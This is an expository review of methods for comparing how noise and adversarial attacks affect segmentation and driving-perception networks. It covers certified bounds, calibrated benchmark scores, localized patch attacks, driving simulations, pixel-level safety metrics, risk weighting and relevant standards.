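Changing several pixels' labels takes a perturbation of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. To find the worst case for an attacker with budget ε, software sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares, starting with the smallest, until the total exceeds ε². Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. Changing the first two labels takes a perturbation of at least 0.05, and changing the first three takes at least 0.13. With a budget of 0.10, an attacker can therefore change at most two, so at least half of the labels stay correct. By the same calculation, an attacker needs a budget of at least 0.13 to make any three of the four wrong.

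On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the method guarantees an average pixel accuracy of 81.8% for a budget of 0.10 and 77.3% for 0.17, and takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Massena and colleagues compared it with SegCertify, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With 80 copies, SegCertify reached 83.1% for a budget of 0.10 but took about a minute per image. With 60 copies, it reached only 53.5%.

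Pixel accuracy makes the guarantee look stronger than it is for small objects. The table shows the lowest IoU the method can guarantee for the class "person" on Cityscapes.

| Budget (L2 norm, values from 0 to 1) | Guaranteed IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.010 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.050 | 11.4% |
| 0.100 | 3.8% |

These budgets are tiny on the common scale. A colour image of this size has 3,145,728 values, so an L2 norm of 0.10 corresponds to a root mean square of 0.014 grey levels. In a stored 8-bit image, an attacker with this budget could change only 650 of those values by one grey level each. The weakest perturbation in the 2020 tests, at ε = 0.25, was 17 times as strong.

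The certificate covers random noise as well as attacks, but only noise within the same budget. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has an L2 norm of about 7, 70 times the budget of 0.10, yet it barely affected the joint network. A certificate is therefore of little use for predicting how ordinary noise will affect a network.

A guaranteed IoU of 3.8% is a lower bound, and attacks may be unable to push the IoU that low. The calculation allows every output change up to a certain size, including changes that no input could produce. On a dataset of cat and dog photographs, the networks did better against real attacks than the certificates guaranteed, and the difference grew with the budget.

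The guarantee also lowers performance on clean images. A version trained for accuracy reached an mIoU of 51.8% on Cityscapes, against 64.6% for the same architecture without the constraint. That version's decisions were still too fragile for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues used a training setting that favours robustness over accuracy. They also excluded transformer-based networks such as SegFormer, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

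Their results on medical images show that the average budget needed to reach a given level of damage can differ from the budget at which the average damage reaches that level. The task was to find polyps, and the damage was the share of polyp pixels that the network missed. With a budget of 0.3, the certificates allow this share to reach 87% on average. Yet the average budget needed to reach 85% is 0.56, almost twice as large. This is probably because a minority of images need very large budgets, which raises the average budget but hardly affects the average damage at 0.3.

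### Calibration by reference networks

Damage can also serve to calibrate the strength of different attacks, if everyone measures it on the same reference networks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, train networks against each attack A and record the best accuracy that any of them keeps at strength ε. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). A network M then receives a score for Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

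UAR(A) = 100 · Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k, M) / Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k)

Acc is M's accuracy under the attack, and the sums run over six attack strengths. The mean UAR (mUAR) averages UAR over six attacks, including adversarial versions of fog and snow, in which the attacker optimises the pattern of the haze or flakes.

Kang and colleagues choose the six strengths of each attack so that its ATA values match those of an L∞ attack as closely as possible. The table shows some results for photographs from 100 classes.

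| Attack | ATA at level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6% | 76.2% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 19.9% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 77.7% | 59.5% | 41.2% |
| Fog | 85.8% | 79.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

The match is good at the mild levels but poor at the harsh ones. Matching by damage also gives different results from matching by power. The L∞ attack at level 3 allows changes of up to 4 grey levels. By interpolation, an L2 attack with a root mean square change of about 2.2 grey levels leaves its reference network with the same accuracy. At equal damage, the L∞ attack therefore has about 5 dB more power if all its changes reach the limit, and less otherwise.

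The score depends on how accurate the reference networks are. A network with an average accuracy of 30% over the six strengths gets a UAR of 49.6 against the L∞ attack but 40.0 against fog, because the reference networks are more accurate in fog. If better training against fog raised the average ATA from 75% to 85%, this network's fog score would fall to 35.3 even though the network had not changed. The ranking of networks under one attack would stay the same, but their ranking by mUAR could change, as it can with the corruption error that uses AlexNet as a reference.

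Kang and colleagues found that training against a stronger L∞ attack, with a limit of 16 grey levels instead of 4, raised the UAR for that attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing with the L∞ attack alone would therefore have favoured the network that was worse against the other attacks.

In a later version of the paper, under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues dropped the reference networks. Their new score is the unweighted average of accuracy under eight attacks, each at a fixed strength, so the chosen strengths now determine how much each attack can affect the score. They also compared the attacks with unoptimised versions of the same effects. Performance under the unoptimised versions followed performance on ImageNet-C, whereas the optimised versions gave results more like those of norm-limited attacks. Averaging over random versions of one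 type of disturbance measures something different from searching for the worst version.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compare a network h with the best accuracy that any network could achieve against each attack P, written acc*(P). Their competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

CR_avg = 100 · average over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

CR_worst = 100 · min over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

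Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues instead use the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on the attack in question. A larger or better-trained network could therefore score above 100. The researchers tested 16 defended networks on small photographs, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. For every network, at least one of the 180 attacks reduced accuracy to a tiny fraction of the reference.

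CR_avg divides the network's accuracy by the reference accuracy at each strength and then averages the ratios, whereas UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing. Suppose the reference has accuracies of 80% and 10% at two strengths, and the network under test has 60% and 2%. UAR is then 62/90, or 68.9%, and CR_avg is the mean of 75% and 20%, or 47.5%. Strong attacks therefore count for more in CR_avg, and so do small errors in a reference accuracy close to zero.

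Dai and colleagues also use the reference network's error rate as a definition of attack strength, which is the most direct answer to the question of whether damage can measure strength. From it they calculate a stability constant:

SC = max |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

Here s is the reference's error rate, P₁ is an attack the network trained on (or no attack), and P₂ is any attack whose strength differs by at most 3 percentage points. The network with the best average score has a constant of 1,901. Since two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, the strengths of the two attacks that produce this constant can differ by at most 0.05 points, or about five images in a test set of 10,000. Retraining the reference could change the constant enormously, so it is a poor measure of how gradually a network's performance declines.

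### Choosing between the options

If a tester sets the strengths of noise and FGSM so that both do equal damage to a reference network, the gap between them disappears for that network. The calibrated tests can still show that another network is unusually weak against one of them, but not how much more harmful an attack is than noise of the same power, because the tester chose the strengths to cancel that difference.

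| Measure | Unit | Cost | Reference network | Noise and attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength at Q = 50% | Grey levels | One curve per perturbation | None | Yes |
| Smallest attack per image | Change in pixel value | A search on every image | None | Yes, with a failure rate for noise |
| First failure coefficient | Share of the software's maximum | Up to 40 tests per image and effect | None | Not in a common unit |
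| Certified radius | L2 norm | Fast to compute, but needs special training | None | One worst-case limit for both |
| UAR | Percentage of reference accuracy | Six tests per attack, plus reference training | ResNet-50 | Possible, but hides the gap |
| Competitiveness ratio | Percentage of reference accuracy | 180 accuracies, plus reference training | ResNet-18 | Possible, but hides the gap |

Sharing reference networks saves computation. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks for their study, but published the calibrated strengths and reference networks in *advex uar*, so others can calculate a UAR without any training. Dai and colleagues save time with a binary search for the smallest successful attack on each image, which gives the accuracy at all 20 strengths. They still found that their benchmark took too much computation for large images. None of these benchmarks provides shared references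 for Cityscapes, so someone would have to train segmentation networks against noise and each attack at several strengths.

If a paper has published its curves, readers can find the strength at a fixed Q without new experiments and choose the threshold that matters to them, such as Q = 90% for a system that tolerates little loss. They cannot reconstruct the curve if the paper reports only the strength at one threshold.

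## Can one score stand for a network's robustness on the road?

A network that performs well under noise can still fail completely under attack, so a single score for both would hide the difference. A segmentation score also doesn't show whether a car would stay in its lane or stop in time. To judge the risk on the road, an engineer needs to know the consequences of a network's errors and how often the car will encounter each disturbance.

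### Does robustness to noise carry over to attacks?

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained one set of networks on everyday disturbances and another on attacks, then tested each set on both. Their score is the ratio Q, calculated with accuracy instead of mIoU. The networks were ResNet-18s that sorted photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish.

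Laugros and colleagues started with 17 common perturbations and kept ten. They dropped JPEG compression and quantisation because these barely affected the network. Training on one type of noise also protected against the other types, and the same was true of blur, so they kept only Gaussian noise and one type of blur from those two groups. They set the lower limit of each perturbation's range at the intensity where an ordinary network's accuracy began to fall, and the upper limit where the image became visually disturbing for people. The attacks used a random ε equivalent to between 1.3 and 12.8 grey levels. Laugros and colleagues did not match the strength of the attacks to that of the noise, so the results allow comparisons between networks but not between noise and attacks.

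| Training | Mean, ten common perturbations | Gaussian noise | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Ten common perturbations | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| FGSM | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| PGD | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Training on the ten perturbations almost eliminated the damage they did, but left the network as vulnerable to FGSM as before. A ratio of 0.02 means an accuracy of about 1.7%, whereas guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. The attack therefore steered the network toward wrong answers as well as hiding the right one.

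Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their finding that resistance to common perturbations did not help against attacks supports this well. The evidence that adversarial training does not affect resistance to common perturbations is weaker, because the mean ratio stayed at 0.85 while the ratios for individual perturbations changed substantially in both directions. Training on PGD raised the ratio for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the ratio for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and for translation from 0.89 to 0.81. The best ratio for Gaussian noise was 0.96, after training on a targeted version of FGSM.

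The gains and losses cancel only because noise and blur each count once. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, the mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, and training on attacks would seem to improve general robustness. The conclusion of independence therefore depends partly on which perturbations are included. For noise alone, training on attacks clearly helped, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues later found in *PRBench*.

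For segmentation, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers far more networks, testing 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. It gives each network two worst-case scores. The reliability measure is the network's score under attacks such as PGD after 20 steps, and the generalisation measure is its lowest score under any corruption at a given severity level.

In the main segmentation results of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, on a dataset of varied everyday scenes, attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels made almost every network fail completely. With nearly every score at zero, these results can't show whether networks that resist corruption also resist attacks. Attacks limited by the L2 norm produced a wider spread of scores, and robustness to them correlated positively but not strongly with robustness to corruption. The paper concludes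 that developers have to work on each kind of robustness deliberately.

Even this modest correlation may overstate the link. Both measures are absolute scores, and networks with better clean scores also did better under the L2 attacks and, to some extent, under corruption. General quality could therefore raise both measures even if the two kinds of robustness were unrelated. Dividing each measure by the clean score, as Q does, would be a simple check. The generalisation measure may also just reflect whichever corruption has the harshest settings, though the benchmark reports that its findings stay the same with averages in place of minimums.

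### Disturbing only part of the image

Sun glare or dirt on a lens often affects one region of the picture. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, tested 14 driving segmentation networks on the Cityscapes validation images with such local disturbances. A mask M marks the disturbed pixels with 1 and the others with 0. With c(x) as the fully corrupted image, the network receives

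x_M = c(x) · M + x · (1 − M)

The benchmark measures accuracy separately inside and outside the mask. Accuracy inside shows whether a network can use clean surroundings to fill in a damaged area, and accuracy outside shows whether the damage spreads. For either region, the relative corruption error is 1 minus the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy.

For natural corruptions, the software disturbed about half of each image, in randomly chosen squares of 256 by 256 pixels. The table compares the transformer SegFormer with a version of DeepLabV3, which relies mainly on convolutions. Their accuracies on clean images were almost the same, 80.9% and 80.6%.

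| Corruption, severity level | SegFormer, inside | DeepLabV3, inside | SegFormer, outside | DeepLabV3, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 60.2% | 40.3% | 79.1% | 67.6% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 42.2% | 16.3% | 77.7% | 58.1% |
| Snow, 5 | 21.1% | 22.3% | 74.5% | 66.1% |
| Brightness, 5 | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 73.0% |

Inside the damaged squares, SegFormer had a large advantage over DeepLabV3 only for noise. Outside the squares, SegFormer did better in every row of the table. Under the strongest noise, it lost about 3 points outside the squares, while DeepLabV3 lost more than 22.

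The order reversed under attack. The attacker could change only a small square in the middle of the image, and the benchmark counted errors only outside that square. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, changes of up to 16 grey levels cut a transformer's accuracy from 73% to 25%, and changes of up to 32 grey levels cut it to 17%. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet encoder was much more robust.

This attack needs little power on the common scale. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, the square covers 1.9% of the area, so a perturbation of 16 grey levels inside it has an ε of at most 2.2 over the whole image. Based on measurements by Becker and colleagues, level 3 Gaussian noise has an ε of about 41, or about 29 if it covers half the image. That noise is at least 22 dB stronger than the attack, yet it lowered SegFormer's accuracy in the clean regions by less than 2 points.

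Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to global attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part in a transformer. The transformer can use clean regions to interpret damaged ones, but a small adversarial patch can also influence the whole scene. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so influence spreads less far. Moving the patch to a corner made little difference to the transformers, which supports this explanation.

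But the evidence covers a narrow range of designs. The only transformers tested were two sizes of SegFormer. PSPNet, a convolutional network that gathers context from the whole image, also lost a lot of accuracy when the patch grew to 200 by 200 pixels, so how far information travels within a network may matter more than whether it is a transformer. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, large versions of SegFormer even showed some resistance to L2 attacks on the whole image.

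The benchmark also measures the worst case across several attacks instead of one. It runs an attack, notes which pixels the network now gets wrong, and then runs another attack aimed only at the pixels that are still correct. A pixel counts as lost if any of the attacks changed its label. For the SegFormers, one attack with the larger patch removed about 60% of the accuracy outside the patch, and five attacks together removed about 95%. This fits the earlier conjecture that one perturbation is a poor compromise when it has to change hundreds of thousands of labels at once, although some of the gain may come from the extra computation. No single image contains all of these errors, so the result shows that an attacker could change the label of nearly any chosen pixel, but not that the attacker could change them all in the same frame.

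To balance the two kinds of robustness, the researchers averaged the outputs of two networks, one that resists attacks better and one that resists noise better:

g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

The attacks were computed on the combined network, which is the fair way to test it. With DeepLabV3 and SegFormer and a weight γ of 0.4, the pair kept most of DeepLabV3's resistance to attacks and made considerably fewer errors under noise. The paper's text and formula contradict each other about which network a larger γ favours, so anyone using the method would have to find the right weight again. Running two networks on every frame also takes more computation.

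### Does a segmentation score predict driving failure?

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) applied the same perturbations to a segmentation network, SegFormer, and a driving network, DAVE-2. SegFormer was tested on computer-rendered street scenes. DAVE-2, which turns each camera image directly into steering and throttle commands, drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, at five intensities of every perturbation. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end in time without leaving the road. The table shows averages over the five intensities.

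| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise harmed the segmentation network more than almost any other perturbation but hardly affected the drives. Snow did the reverse in Udacity. Over the 31 perturbations that both networks faced, the correlation between segmentation IoU and driving success is 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car, so the segmentation score would not have helped predict which perturbations would push the car off the road.

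These results show that a ranking of perturbations from one network and task may not hold for another. They don't prove that segmentation scores are useless for predicting crashes, because DAVE-2 doesn't use the SegFormer's output and the two networks saw different images. Success rates in the two simulators also have a correlation of only 0.30, although the same type of network drove in both. A fairer test would connect a segmentation network to a planner, perturb the camera images, and record both the mIoU and how the car drove.

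A drive can also count as successful even when the car drives poorly. In Udacity, 86% of the drives with Gaussian noise were successful, but in those drives the car's jitter, a measure of unsteady steering, rose from 2.8% to 44.8%, which passengers would notice.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that training on artificial perturbations improved performance in simulated weather. After one more round of training, the segmentation network's IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The driving network's success rate on a set of harder roads rose from 14% to 57% in fog. The perturbations may not account for all of these gains, because both networks also trained on new scenes or roads and improved in normal conditions. The study included no adversarial attacks.

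In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on two tasks: estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with the network from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, and finding stop signs with the detector YOLOv8. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Perturbation | Average distance error, vehicle within 20 m | Stop-sign detection (average precision) |
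|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 m | 70.5% |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 72.7% |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 95.1% |

Auto-PGD did the most damage to distance estimation, where noise was almost harmless, but the least to stop sign detection, where noise did the most. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD had little effect on stop sign detection because the detector only had to recognise one class. But the paper doesn't report the strength of any of the perturbations, so the noise on the stop signs may have been much stronger than the attack. Testing all three perturbations at the same ε would show whether their ranking really reverses between the two tasks.

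The distance errors are easier to relate to safety than a loss of precision. A positive error means that the vehicle ahead seems further away than it is, so an average error of 34 metres for a vehicle less than 20 metres away could keep a car from braking. However, positive and negative errors can cancel out in the averages. If noise made the estimate 10 metres too long in one frame and 10 metres too short in the next, the average error would be near zero. The typical size of the error, ignoring its sign, would be a better measure of the harm that noise does.

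### Errors that matter

Even a correct detection can come too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judge the detection of a stop sign by whether the car still has room to stop. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

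d = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) needs a little under 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt, assuming a reaction time of about one second. The test requires five detectors to have an average confidence of at least 0.75 in the sign before a car at that speed comes within 25.55 metres of it.

In one simulated scene, with clear weather and no attack, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. By the same formula, a car that recognises the sign at 13.55 metres can stop in time if it is travelling at up to about 31 km/h on a dry road or 22 km/h on a wet one. Whether the same detector output is safe therefore depends on the car's speed, which a score computed from the images alone cannot account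 for.

Vassilev and colleagues saw similar problems with a real car when a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors all missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance. At 10 miles per hour, they detected the sign early, but about 10 metres away their average confidence suddenly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. This lapse would barely lower a detection score averaged over all frames of the approach, yet it could make a car stop braking at the wrong moment.

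The 0.75 threshold is specific to this test, and the researchers do not offer it as a general safety limit. The average over five detectors is also harder to apply to a car that runs only one. Other developers can borrow the method of working out when the car needs a result and checking whether it arrives by then.

For segmentation, the position of the errors matters as well as their timing. In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) start from the real-world size of a pixel. If an image 1,080 pixels high shows a 10-metre-high slice of the world at a distance of 50 metres, each pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres of height, so a block of wrong pixels can hide something that matters but a single one can't.

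Their check has three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, which in their experiment is the lower middle of the image.
2. Ignore errors on the border of an object if the network chose the class on the other side of the border, because the planner should leave a safety margin anyway.
3. Slide square windows over the remaining errors, starting from the smallest size that could matter. If the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a set limit, the image is unsafe.

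In the experiment, the smallest window was 20 by 20 pixels and the limit on the share of wrong pixels was one half. A block of 200 wrong pixels in the critical region is therefore enough to make an image unsafe, while 10,000 wrong pixels scattered thinly across the image may not be. Larger windows need checking too, because they can have a higher share of errors than any smaller window. For example, errors in the four corners of a 3 by 3 square fill four ninths of it, but no 2 by 2 square within it contains more than one error. The total number of errors limits how large a window needs checking, which saves most of the work. With 10,000 errors, no window of 142 by 142 pixels or more can be half wrong.

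Cheng and colleagues show two Cityscapes images for which the check and the usual score disagree. The network labelled about 86% of the pixels correctly in one and 84% in the other, but only the first was unsafe according to the check. The two images only illustrate the idea, since nobody tested whether a car would have driven dangerously. The check's settings also involve risky choices. A pedestrian at the edge of the picture may be about to step into the road, and the basic version treats every class alike, so confusing a car with a truck counts as much as confusing it with the road.

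A tester could easily add such a check to a test at equal signal-to-noise ratio by reporting, at each ε, both Q and the share of images that become unsafe. The two measures would differ most for an attack that makes cars vanish, which can leave Q above 90% while wiping out whole blocks of pixels in front of the vehicle.

### How likely is the disturbance?

Q measures the damage once a perturbation is present. Risk also depends on how often the perturbation occurs and how serious the resulting failure is:

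risk = P(disturbance) · P(failure, given the disturbance) · harm of the failure

Every camera produces noise, and most drivers regularly meet rain, glare and partly hidden signs. The attacks in the tests at equal SNR require someone who knows the network's weights, can change the image before the network receives it, and wants to cause harm. As an invented example, suppose strong noise occurs on one drive in ten and causes a failure on 1% of those drives, while an attack occurs on one drive in a million and succeeds 90% of the time. Noise then causes about 1,100 times as many failures as attacks do, even though an attack is 90 times as likely to cause a failure when it occurs.

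Attacks do far more damage when the attacker has access to the network. In tests by Laugros and colleagues, an ordinary network kept 2% of its clean accuracy when FGSM used the network's own gradient and 68% when the attacker had to compute the gradient on a different network. For PGD, the figures were 0% and 73%. The attack strengths came from the same range in both cases, so the gap is due to what the attacker knows, not how much the image changes. PGD was the stronger attack with full access but slightly the weaker one without it. Testing with full access is therefore the right way to look for a network's weaknesses, but it overstates what an outsider can do.

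An attacker who can alter every pixel between the camera and the network may also have easier options, such as replacing the whole picture. Attacks that don't need this access, such as stickers and altered signs, may be the most relevant on the road, but equal SNR describes them worst.

However, multiplying by a probability works less well for attacks than for weather. An attacker can look for the weakest network and may use the same method on every car that runs the same software. A successful attack can also make further attacks more likely. A low rate of past attacks is thus weak evidence about the future, and a developer may have to protect against attacks that have never happened. For noise, measured frequencies are a sound basis for weighting the tests, but few benchmarks use them. The driving results above, for example, give all five intensities of each perturbation equal weight.

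### Standards and law

The main rules in this area don't set a common scale for noise and attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and says developers should address threats such as inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate. It sets no limit on perturbation strength and no minimum score. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle approval rules, but the Act requires future rules for AI safety components in vehicles to take its requirements into account.

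The ISO/IEC 24029 international standards describe statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing a neural network's robustness. ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive safety requirements for their own system and back them with evidence. Both are frameworks for choosing and justifying tests. An older report, ISO/TR 4804, has an appendix on the safety of neural networks, but Cheng and colleagues point out that its detailed example covers three-dimensional object detection, not segmentation.

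A manufacturer could use Q at equal signal-to-noise ratio as part of its evidence under any of these frameworks. It would still have to explain why the tested strengths match what its cameras encounter and why the remaining mIoU is enough for the car to drive safely.
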